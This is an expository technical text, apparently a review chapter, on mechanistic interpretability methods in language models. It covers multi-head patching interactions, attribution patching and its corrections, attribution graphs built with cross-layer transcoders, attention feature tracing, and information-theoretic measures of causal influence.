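Kadu and colleagues show why patching one head at a time generally can't establish whether a patch that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head had changed.

Suppose head A feeds into head B, and one number describes each head's output, a for A and b for B. Each pair of values is then a point on a plane. Patching A changes a, and B then recomputes b. In the simplest case, the results lie on a straight line, b = ma + c. Patching B changes b but leaves a at its clean value a₀, so the results lie on the vertical line a = a₀. Every result lies on one of these two lines, however many donor prompts or intermediate values a researcher tries.

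Now add this term to any account of how the two heads affect the output:

λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first bracket is zero when only B is patched, and the second is zero when only A is patched. So the new account predicts the same results as the old one in every single-head experiment, for any λ.

Suppose a, b and the logit difference are measured from their clean values, and B copies any change in A. The logit difference then changes by a + b on one account and by a + b + a(b − a) on a rival account.

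| a | b | Intervention | First account | Rival account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Patch A and let B recompute | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | Patch B | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Patch both | 3 | 4 |

Both accounts give the same values for the first three rows, the only rows that single-head patching can test. They differ on whether B's effect depends on A. While A is clean, moving b from 0 to 2 adds 2 in both accounts. Once A has changed, the same move adds 2 in the first account and 4 in the rival one.

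How A's output reaches B determines which interactions can be missed. Through a straight-line connection, even a simple product of the two can go undetected. Through the normalisation step that Kadu and colleagues analysed, only polynomial terms of degree five or higher can, and through a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights), none can. The problem grows with the number of components. A general cubic in two variables has 10 coefficients, and patching along two straight lines determines only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, the undetermined share is 71%.

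In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the states reached by patching A scattered around a line, so no cubic interaction would have been completely undetectable. But the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large when both sites changed as when only one did. This analysis measures how well an experiment could detect such an interaction and doesn't establish whether the network contains one.

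### The four-point contrast

To look for the interaction itself, Kadu and colleagues ran the two missing interventions. Let Y(u,v) be the logit difference with A's output set to u and B's output set to v, where 0 stands for a head's clean output and not for a vector of zeros. The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u,v) − Y(u,0) − Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)

The first two terms give B's effect after A has changed, and the last two subtract B's effect while A is clean. If T is zero, B's effect is the same in both cases. In the table above, T is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 on the first account and 4 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 2 on the rival one. Patching B alone gives the last two terms, but neither kind of single-head patch gives the first two. The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured has the same form, with the rest of the network in place of head A.

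Kadu and colleagues tested four S-Inhibition heads as A and three Name Movers as B. They used three prompts and 256 combinations of outputs for each pair of heads, and 31 of the 36 runs passed their checks. In the median run, the typical size of T (its root mean square) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest deviation for any single combination in a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

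They then preregistered two criteria and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight templates. T had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. All eight templates met both criteria. The first was lenient, since 0.10 logits is more than ten times what they had already found. The second was stricter, but it still allowed T to reach roughly 6.5% of a typical effect, because the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment.

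A planned comparison with four early heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive. T was well above numerical noise in all 281 runs with the S-Inhibition heads but in only 111 of 268 control runs. The controls are also in layers 0 to 3, while the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference might have reflected depth rather than function. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory.

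The result is also narrow, because the experiment forced the Name Movers' output. S-Inhibition heads affect the task mainly by changing that output, so forcing it blocks their main route. The experiment shows only that a given Name Mover output has nearly the same effect on the logits whatever the S-Inhibition head is writing. The circuit of Wang and colleagues implies that the Name Mover often wouldn't produce that output after the S-Inhibition head had changed.

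Kadu and colleagues also could not have inferred the result from ordinary patching data. A cubic formula fitted to the single-head results had a median error of 7.45 logits in predicting the measured values of T, compared with 0.01 for always predicting zero.

A single-component score therefore describes a component in one setting and may not hold in others. The effect was nearly constant over the tested range for the S-Inhibition and Name Mover pairs, but another change of context altered head 9.9's score almost ninefold. Testing every setting is impossible, since GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads, so researchers have to choose tests that fit the claim. Someone who plans to prune half the heads needs to know how a head behaves when the others are missing, while someone explaining the normal computation should vary the other heads over states that ordinary text produces.

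A component can have a definite function even if its effect varies across contexts. For example, head 10.2 has about six times as large an effect when the Name Movers fail, so a good description of its function has to mention them.

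## Gradient attributions and attribution graphs

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so patching each one at every position of a 15-token prompt would take more than 550,000 runs. Current models are far larger, so researchers usually estimate most of these effects without running the patches.

### Estimating a patch from a slope

The standard estimate is attribution patching. Let a be a component's activity in the clean run, a′ its activity in the donor run and M the readout. The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the readout changes with each number in a. If the readout kept changing at that rate all the way from a to a′, patching would change it by

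(a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, put the cost at two forward passes, which save the clean and donor activity, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all components at once.

The estimate is the first term of a Taylor series. Writing δ for a′ − a, the true effect is

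M(a′) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H contains the second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching drops everything after the first term. It is exact if the rest of the network responds in a straight line, and poor if the slope changes a lot between a and a′.

Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John". If z is the attention score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the softmax gives "Mary" a weight of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let the readout be four times this weight, so its slope with respect to z is 4σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Suppose also that patching an earlier component changes z.

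| z in the clean run | z after patching | Weight on "Mary" | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 6 | −6 | 0.998 to 0.002 | −0.12 | −3.98 |
| 0 | −6 | 0.50 to 0.002 | −6.00 | −1.99 |

In the first row, the curve is almost straight between the two points, and the estimate is only 2% too high. In the second row, the softmax is saturated. "Mary" already gets nearly all the attention, so a small change in z makes almost no difference, and the estimate is 3% of the actual effect, which eliminates the readout. In the third row, the slope is steepest at the start and then flattens, so the estimate is three times too large.

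Both errors occur in real networks. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimates for individual connections explained only 27% of the variance in the patched effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for saturation, which is that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), or about 6 for a weight of 0.0025. The slope at the starting point is of little use for predicting what happens as the score moves away from that point.

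### Repairing the estimate

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the clean value with the average slope along the line from a to a′. With enough points the result equals the true effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In the second row of the table, ten evenly spaced points give −3.98. This takes ten backward passes for one component, while patching it directly takes one forward pass. The method saves time only if all components move from clean to donor together, so that each backward pass gives the slopes for every component. The result then no longer estimates the effect of patching one component by itself.

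*AtP* (2024) corrects for the softmax by recomputing the attention weights exactly for queries and keys, and using the gradient only for what comes after them. This gives the right answer in all three rows above, because the readout there is a linear function of the weight. Without this correction, many queries and keys with large effects had very low estimates.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The propagation rules treat several quantities as constants on the backward pass, including the attention weights, the normalisation denominators, and the factor by which a neuron's nonlinear function scales its input. On 100 Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patching, compared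 with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

Holding attention weights constant leaves out any effect a component has by changing them, and this correlation doesn't show that omission. In the example above, the patched component acts only by changing an attention weight, so RelP would give it a score of zero in every row. The S-Inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing attention weights.

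*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) computes the missing second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, and adds it to the estimate. It also uses the size of this term relative to the first-order estimate as a reliability score, where a high score means the estimate could be badly wrong. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, and little from the patched component's own nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

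On Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2, attribution patching's error for the five most important heads averaged 18% of the range of true effects. One correction lowered this to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. Head 4.11 ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. On prompts about facts in Gemma-2-2B, the error fell only from 52% to 41%, and integrated gradients with ten points did no better, perhaps because the readout changes too abruptly along the path for so few points to capture.

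In the table above, the reliability score in the second row is about 6, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use. The estimate in the third row is three times too large, but its score is zero because a sigmoid has no curvature at its steepest point. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

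A more basic problem is that, by Zhang and Wang's own count, each correction takes one forward and two backward passes per component, whereas an actual patch takes one forward pass and is exact. For a short list of suspected components, running the patches seems simpler. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, and its method uses a few real patches to correct the remaining estimates.

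Attribution patching is still a good way to draw up that list. It recovered 95% of the top 20 heads in Zhang and Wang's test on GPT-2. But a low estimate is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, especially if the component acts through attention.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Even an accurate slope doesn't explain why an effect is large or small. A direction in activation space may have little effect because later layers don't respond to it, because it changes the output in a different way from the one measured, or because the prompt doesn't allow the measured change. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, developed a way to distinguish these reasons.

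They measure how strongly a network expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let r be 1 for each of these tokens and 0 for every other token. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the activation. The softmax then turns these into changes in probability. A token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the average, and the gain is proportional to the probability it already had. Adding up the gains over the concept's tokens gives a covariance between r and Jv, with each token weighted by its probability p. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

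change in the concept's probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv)

- **Capacity**, σₚ(Jv), is how much the vector changes the output at all, in any respect.
- **Responsiveness**, σₚ(r), is how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the concept's tokens have a total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is small when P is near 0 or 1.
- **Alignment**, corrₚ(r, Jv), is whether the change favors the concept's tokens over others.

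In a vocabulary of three colors, "green" has probability 0.1, "blue" 0.6 and "red" 0.3. The concept is green, so the responsiveness is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 regardless of the direction.

| Change in the logits of green, blue, red | Capacity | Alignment | Change in the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.49 | −0.41 | −0.06 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

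The second direction moves the output more than the first but makes "green" less likely. The third raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition with 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, another language model wrote a set of texts that expressed it and a set of neutral texts. The tokens that occurred only in the texts expressing the concept defined r. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gave one direction for the concept, and a linear probe trained to tell the sets apart gave another.

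They then added the first kind of direction to activations in 16,000 passages of web text, and sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the effect on the concept's probability was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding the direction could reduce the concept's probability.

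The formula implies that the effect shrinks when one factor is small, at least for small interventions. Experiments show that it also shrinks for interventions large enough to be useful. The two percentages can't be used to rank the factors, because the gap between the top and bottom quarters may be wider for one factor than for another.

The experiments also distinguish directions that respond to a concept from directions that can change the output. Activity along a direction may rise whenever a text expresses trust, so a linear probe can use it to detect trust even if later layers barely use that direction. Capacity measures how much later layers use a direction, without reference to any concept. In the median case, it was concentrated in 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream, and these directions changed with the context. When Shafran and Geva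 restricted probes to high-capacity directions, the probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but adding the restricted probes to activations steered the models' output 17% to 118% better.

High capacity doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Given "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a researcher can add the direction for green at any position. Capacity is highest at the last position, but alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. Adding the direction at that earlier word changes the probability of "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last position.

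A direction's score therefore depends partly on the prompt. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in several contexts. When they used the best direction from one context in another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the new context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A direction that scores low on one prompt may still have a large effect on another, where the concept is a plausible output and the later layers are sensitive to that direction.

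### Building an attribution graph

A list of scores also leaves out how the components affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that maps these connections for a single prompt. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

MLPs are the main obstacle, because the effect of one input to an MLP depends on all the others. The method therefore studies a substitute in which most of the interactions are simple sums:

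1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. It consists of features, each of which reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at an average token.
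2. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and treat them as constants from then on.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
4. Calculate an edge from every active feature, error node and input token to each later feature and to the output logits.

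The weight of an edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) is a linear weight. It adds up all the routes from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Because everything between two features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its input, before the feature applies its threshold.

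Attribution patching estimates that setting the source to zero would change the target's input by (0 − a(s)) × w(s→t), which is the edge weight with its sign reversed. The estimate is exact here because steps 1 and 2 made the target's input linear in the source's activation. Zero is also a more natural replacement value for a feature than for an attention head, since nearly all features are inactive on any given token.

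With its error nodes, the substitute reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence that the substitute works the same way, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The errors are also specific to one prompt, so the match holds only for that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Without error nodes or frozen values, the features of the largest transcoder gave the research model's top next token on about half of a set of test prompts. The original model got these prompts right with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder.

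### Influence, pruning and two scores

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a graph with invented numbers has three nodes: the token "Dallas", a feature for Texas and the logit of "Austin". "Dallas" contributes 4 to the Texas feature, giving it an activation of 4. The weight from the feature to the logit is 0.75, so that edge is 4 × 0.75 = 3. "Dallas" also contributes 1 directly to the logit.

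To measure influence along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a matrix A, with a row for each target:

| Target | From "Dallas" | From the Texas feature |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 1 | 0 |
| "Austin" logit | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The matrix A contains the paths with one step. Multiplying it by itself gives the paths with two steps, and here there is only one, from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin", with a strength of 1 × 0.75. Adding up paths of every length gives

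B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The influence of "Dallas" on the logit is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and that of the Texas feature is 0.75.

Influence is computed from absolute values, which hide cancellation, so a node can rank as highly influential even when removing it would not change the answer. If the direct edge from "Dallas" to the logit were −3, deleting "Dallas" would remove both that −3 and the 3 that arrives through the Texas feature. The logit would not change, but the influence of "Dallas" would still be 1.

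A full graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges in the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Two scores, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

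Suppose only 3 of the Texas feature's 4 units come from "Dallas" and the last one comes from an error node. The paths from "Dallas" now carry 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.81, which is the replacement score. The completeness score is the weighted average of how much of each node's input is explained. This is 75% for the feature and 100% for the logit, so with weights of 0.75 and 1, the score is 0.89. Completeness is the more lenient score because an error early in a path lowers the explained share of only one node, while the replacement score excludes the error's whole path to the logit.

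One of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph of the same prompt built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

The name "replacement score" is misleading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of reconstruction, meaning how closely the transcoder copies each MLP's output. A measure of replacement would test whether the substitute as a whole behaves like the original, including when a researcher perturbs it.

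### What an edge measures

An edge weight measures a direct effect in the substitute model, on one prompt, with attention fixed. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the substitute. For the same original model and the same prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built from separate transcoders contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer.

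The shorter graph is easier to read, and the seven steps may just be the model refreshing the same information as it passes through the layers. But Ameisen and colleagues also found that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other along the way, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If they also do this in the original model, the graph is wrong about the mechanism even though every number in it is correct for the substitute model.

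Graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and places suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The suppressed features are off when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, so by default they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones.

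*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that an attribution graph built on a substitute model explains the substitute first, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. The paper compares the substitute to a model organism in biology. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, because two different mechanisms could produce the same outputs on every test. Perturbing both models is a better test, since different mechanisms will often respond differently.

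### Perturbing the original model

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", its graph contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model by setting them to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the size pathways mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. This is good evidence that the last-digit and size pathways have different functions. The pattern did not hold exactly for the features for a number ending in 9. Suppressing those gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

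In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the output better than direct edges alone or how active the feature was.

Some of this agreement follows from the experimental setup. Ameisen and colleagues froze the original model's attention patterns during these experiments, as they are frozen in the graph. A direct edge from one feature to another is then almost certain to pass the test, because the intervention adds the same vector that was used to calculate the edge. The more informative test is whether the effects continue as predicted through further features. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with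 the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer.

A more demanding test applies the same perturbation to the substitute model and the original, then compares how their internal activity changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with every further layer. The direction of the substitute's change became gradually less accurate, while its size could end up very wrong, possibly because the substitute can't readjust its normalisation. Larger transcoders, which copy the MLPs more accurately, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

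This last result is a reason not to judge a graph by its reconstruction. It also means that an edge between features in neighboring layers is more trustworthy than a long chain, though researchers usually want to explain the chain.

### Adding attention to the graph

Freezing attention sometimes changes the measured effect only slightly. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports one set of measurements in which 90% of the effect of patching a whole activation remained when the attention weights were held fixed. In other cases, the attention pattern is what needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of attribution graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that token.

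Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill this gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each computed from a residual stream that can be written as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, plus terms for biases and errors. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge.

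On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. This suggests that other heads normally compensate.

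Attention also mattered when the model judged whether a banana is yellow or red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" fed strongly into the features behind the answer, but different heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the color matched and another set when it didn't. Swapping the color features in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that combined all heads into one edge would not have shown this difference between heads.

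The extension has its own limitations. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with features learned from the residual stream at each layer. Effects through MLPs are therefore no longer linear, and the measured effects may hold only very close to the prompt they studied. The method also explains each attention score separately, but the softmax makes attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. The explanation can therefore miss that a head may attend to one word because the alternatives scored badly.

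Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, now offers attribution graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features as well as transcoders, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes a graph that follows the query, key and value branches of attention without training a substitute model. This avoids the question of whether a transcoder is faithful, but the graph's nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, which are harder to interpret than features.

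## Information-theoretic influence in networks

Measuring influence in bits over the whole output distribution captures effects that a logit difference between two words misses. Suppose a component has two equally common states. In one, the model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 40% each and "the" 20%. In the other, it gives each name 10% and "the" 80%. The logit difference between the names is zero in both states, but the component's state provides 0.28 bits of information about the next word.

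Bits don't show the direction of an effect, though. Suppose the only possible words are the two names, and a component is on half the time. The component carries 0.15 bits whether switching it on raises the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 90% or lowers it to 10%, so a Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover could get the same score. Bits also don't depend on what the words mean, so swapping "Mary" for "Maria" counts as much as swapping "yes" for "no".

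### Predicting the output without affecting it

Ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) gives the example of a message and the copy that a receiver decodes. Each carries the same amount of information about the other, but overwriting the decoded copy leaves the message unchanged.

The direction of influence in a network is usually clear, because later layers can't affect earlier ones within a run. Shared causes are a bigger problem, since every component processes the same prompt. Ay (2020) describes a minimal case in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* that is easy to restate in terms of neurons. Neurons A and B are both on when the answer is "Mary" and both off when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. Later layers read only B.

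| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the answer, from observation | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Extra information if the other neuron is already known | 0 | 0 |
| Answers that change when a researcher flips the neuron | None | All |
| Information about the answer, from intervention | 0 | 1 bit |

Neuron A predicts the output perfectly and has no effect on it. Observation can't distinguish the two neurons, because they never differ.

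The last row uses information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008. In the notation of Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, it is

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x̂) log₂ [p(y|x̂) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x̂′)]

where hats again mark interventions. For each setting of X, the formula compares the outputs under that setting with the average over all settings. Without the hats, it is ordinary mutual information. It equals the mutual causal information of Griffiths and colleagues when the settings are as common as they are in normal use. A second version holds other variables at chosen values, which can isolate a direct effect.

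Feedback can also make observation and intervention give different results. When a language model writes a text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so its outputs affect later activations. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that, when two sequences influence each other in this way, the average gap between observing one sequence and setting it equals the information that flows back into it from the other.

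### Two rankings of the same neurons

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared observation with intervention in five Qwen and Gemma models. Each prompt contained a record pairing a website with its IP address and asked for one of the two. Using zero ablation and further checks, they found one to nine attention heads in each model that mattered more for this task than for control questions.

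Kadir and colleagues then ranked the "neurons" in these heads, by which they mean single dimensions of a head's output, in two ways:

- The ablation ranking measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token falls when the neuron is zero at every position.
- The information-gain ranking sorts the neuron's activity at the last position into eight bins. It then measures how many bits the bin provides about whether the prompt asked for network information or posed an arithmetic question.

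They also used the top neuron in the ablation ranking to build a detector for network prompts. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random network prompt above a random control prompt, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Top neurons in the two rankings | AUC of the top ablation neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | The same neuron | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Different neurons in the same head | 0.665 |
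| Qwen3.5-9B | Neurons in different heads | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Different neurons in the same head | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Different neurons in the same head | 0.969 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues explain that one formula measures how suppressing a neuron affects retrieval, while the other measures how closely the neuron's activity is associated with the task label. They also suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, but they didn't test this by ablating neurons together.

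The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, the neuron ranked highest by ablation separates the prompts almost perfectly, so its information gain must be close to the maximum of 1 bit, and another neuron could outrank it by only a tiny margin. The agreement about the head in Qwen3-8B isn't evidence that the methods match, because only one head was left to choose from. Kadir and colleagues compared only the top neurons, in one run per model. They also measured information gain about the type of prompt, not the model's output, so the rankings could differ even if observing and intervening gave the same ranking for the output.

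### Information transfer and causal effect

Observational measures can still be useful when a researcher knows the causes. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. All cells update at once, and each cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They used rule 54, under which patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background. Researchers usually think of gliders as carrying information across the row.

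Lizier and Prokopenko compared information flow with transfer entropy, which measures how much a source helps to predict a cell's next state once the cell's own past is known. Transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbor averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits if the observer also knew the state of the cell on the neighbor's other side. Information flow averaged 0.523 bits. It is about half a bit because, under the rule, a cell's left neighbor determines its next state when its right neighbor is off but has no effect when its right neighbor is on.

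Transfer entropy was high in the gliders and almost zero in the background, where a cell's past already predicts its future. Information flow was about equally strong in both, because changing a neighbor would change the cell in either place. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct and recommend using information flow to find the causes, then transfer entropy to study the computation.

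They found that information flow correctly identified influence throughout the row but did not pick out the gliders. A network component may likewise get a high causal score because later layers would respond to a change in it, even if nothing informative is happening there on the prompts in question.

### The choice of intervention protocol

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, start from a practical question: how much less uncertain is Y after someone sets X? Their answer is the causal information gain,

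H(Y) − Σ p′(x) H(Y | do(X = x))

where "do" marks an intervention. The distribution p′, which they call the intervention protocol, specifies how often the experimenter chooses each setting.

An ice-cream shop illustrates causal information gain. Warm weather increases both sales and the number of people in shorts, and advertising also increases sales. The number of people in shorts provides 0.56 bits of information about sales, more than the 0.41 bits from advertising. But the causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so of the two, only advertising offers any control over sales.

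Causal information gain can be negative, as Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, prove with an example that also works for a neuron. The neuron is on for a tenth of prompts. When it is off, the model always answers "John", and when it is on, the model answers "Mary" or "John" with equal probability. Normally, then, the model answers "Mary" 5% of the time, and the answer has an entropy of 0.29 bits. (Simoes and colleagues print 2.04 bits, which is impossible for two outcomes. Their own formula gives 0.29.)

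| Share of runs in which the experimenter turns the neuron on | Causal information gain (bits) | Mutual causal information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.1, as in normal use | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.71 | 0 |

The two measures have different baselines. Causal information gain compares the intervention with the undisturbed model, so it is negative when intervening makes the answer harder to predict. Mutual causal information compares each setting with the average over the settings, so it can't be negative, but it is zero if the experimenter always chooses the same setting.

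A ranking by gain would put the neuron below one with no effect, although its negative gain doesn't mean it has less influence. The gain can also increase along a causal chain, which ordinary mutual information never does. In another example from Simoes and colleagues, setting X leaves two possible states for an intermediate variable, but both lead to the same final state. The gain is 0.5 bits for the intermediate variable and 1 bit for the final one. A component can therefore appear to have more control over the output than over the layer its influence passes through.

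### How much one state matters

These measures average over the states of a component, which can hide a rare state with a large effect. Schamberg and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Winning changes how much a person spends, but so few people win that, on average, knowing whether someone has won gives almost no information about their spending.

They therefore measure the effect of a single state x by how far it moves the output distribution from its average:

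effect of x = D( p(Y|x̂) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(Y|x̂′) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging this effect over all states, weighted by how often they occur, gives the information flow.

A learned feature might be active on one prompt in a thousand and make the model refuse, where it would otherwise always comply. The information flow is only 0.011 bits, but the effect of the active state is almost 10 bits. A search by average influence would probably discard this feature, even though it fully determines whether the model refuses.

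Comparing entropies can miss such effects. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, an outcome has a probability of 20% on average, and one state of the cause raises it to 80%. The entropy is the same at 20% and 80%, so the difference is zero, but the divergence is 1.2 bits. The divergence can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a state raised or lowered the outcome's probability.

Conditioning on earlier events changes the measured influence of components that pass information on. Suppose X sends a message to Z, which sends it to Y, and each step has a 1% chance of flipping it. If we know X's message, Z's state has an effect on Y of only 0.004 bits when Z repeats the message, but 5.5 bits when Z flips it. Schamberg and colleagues suggest that the credit in the first case belongs to X, which set off a chain reaction, though they don't claim this is the only defensible view.

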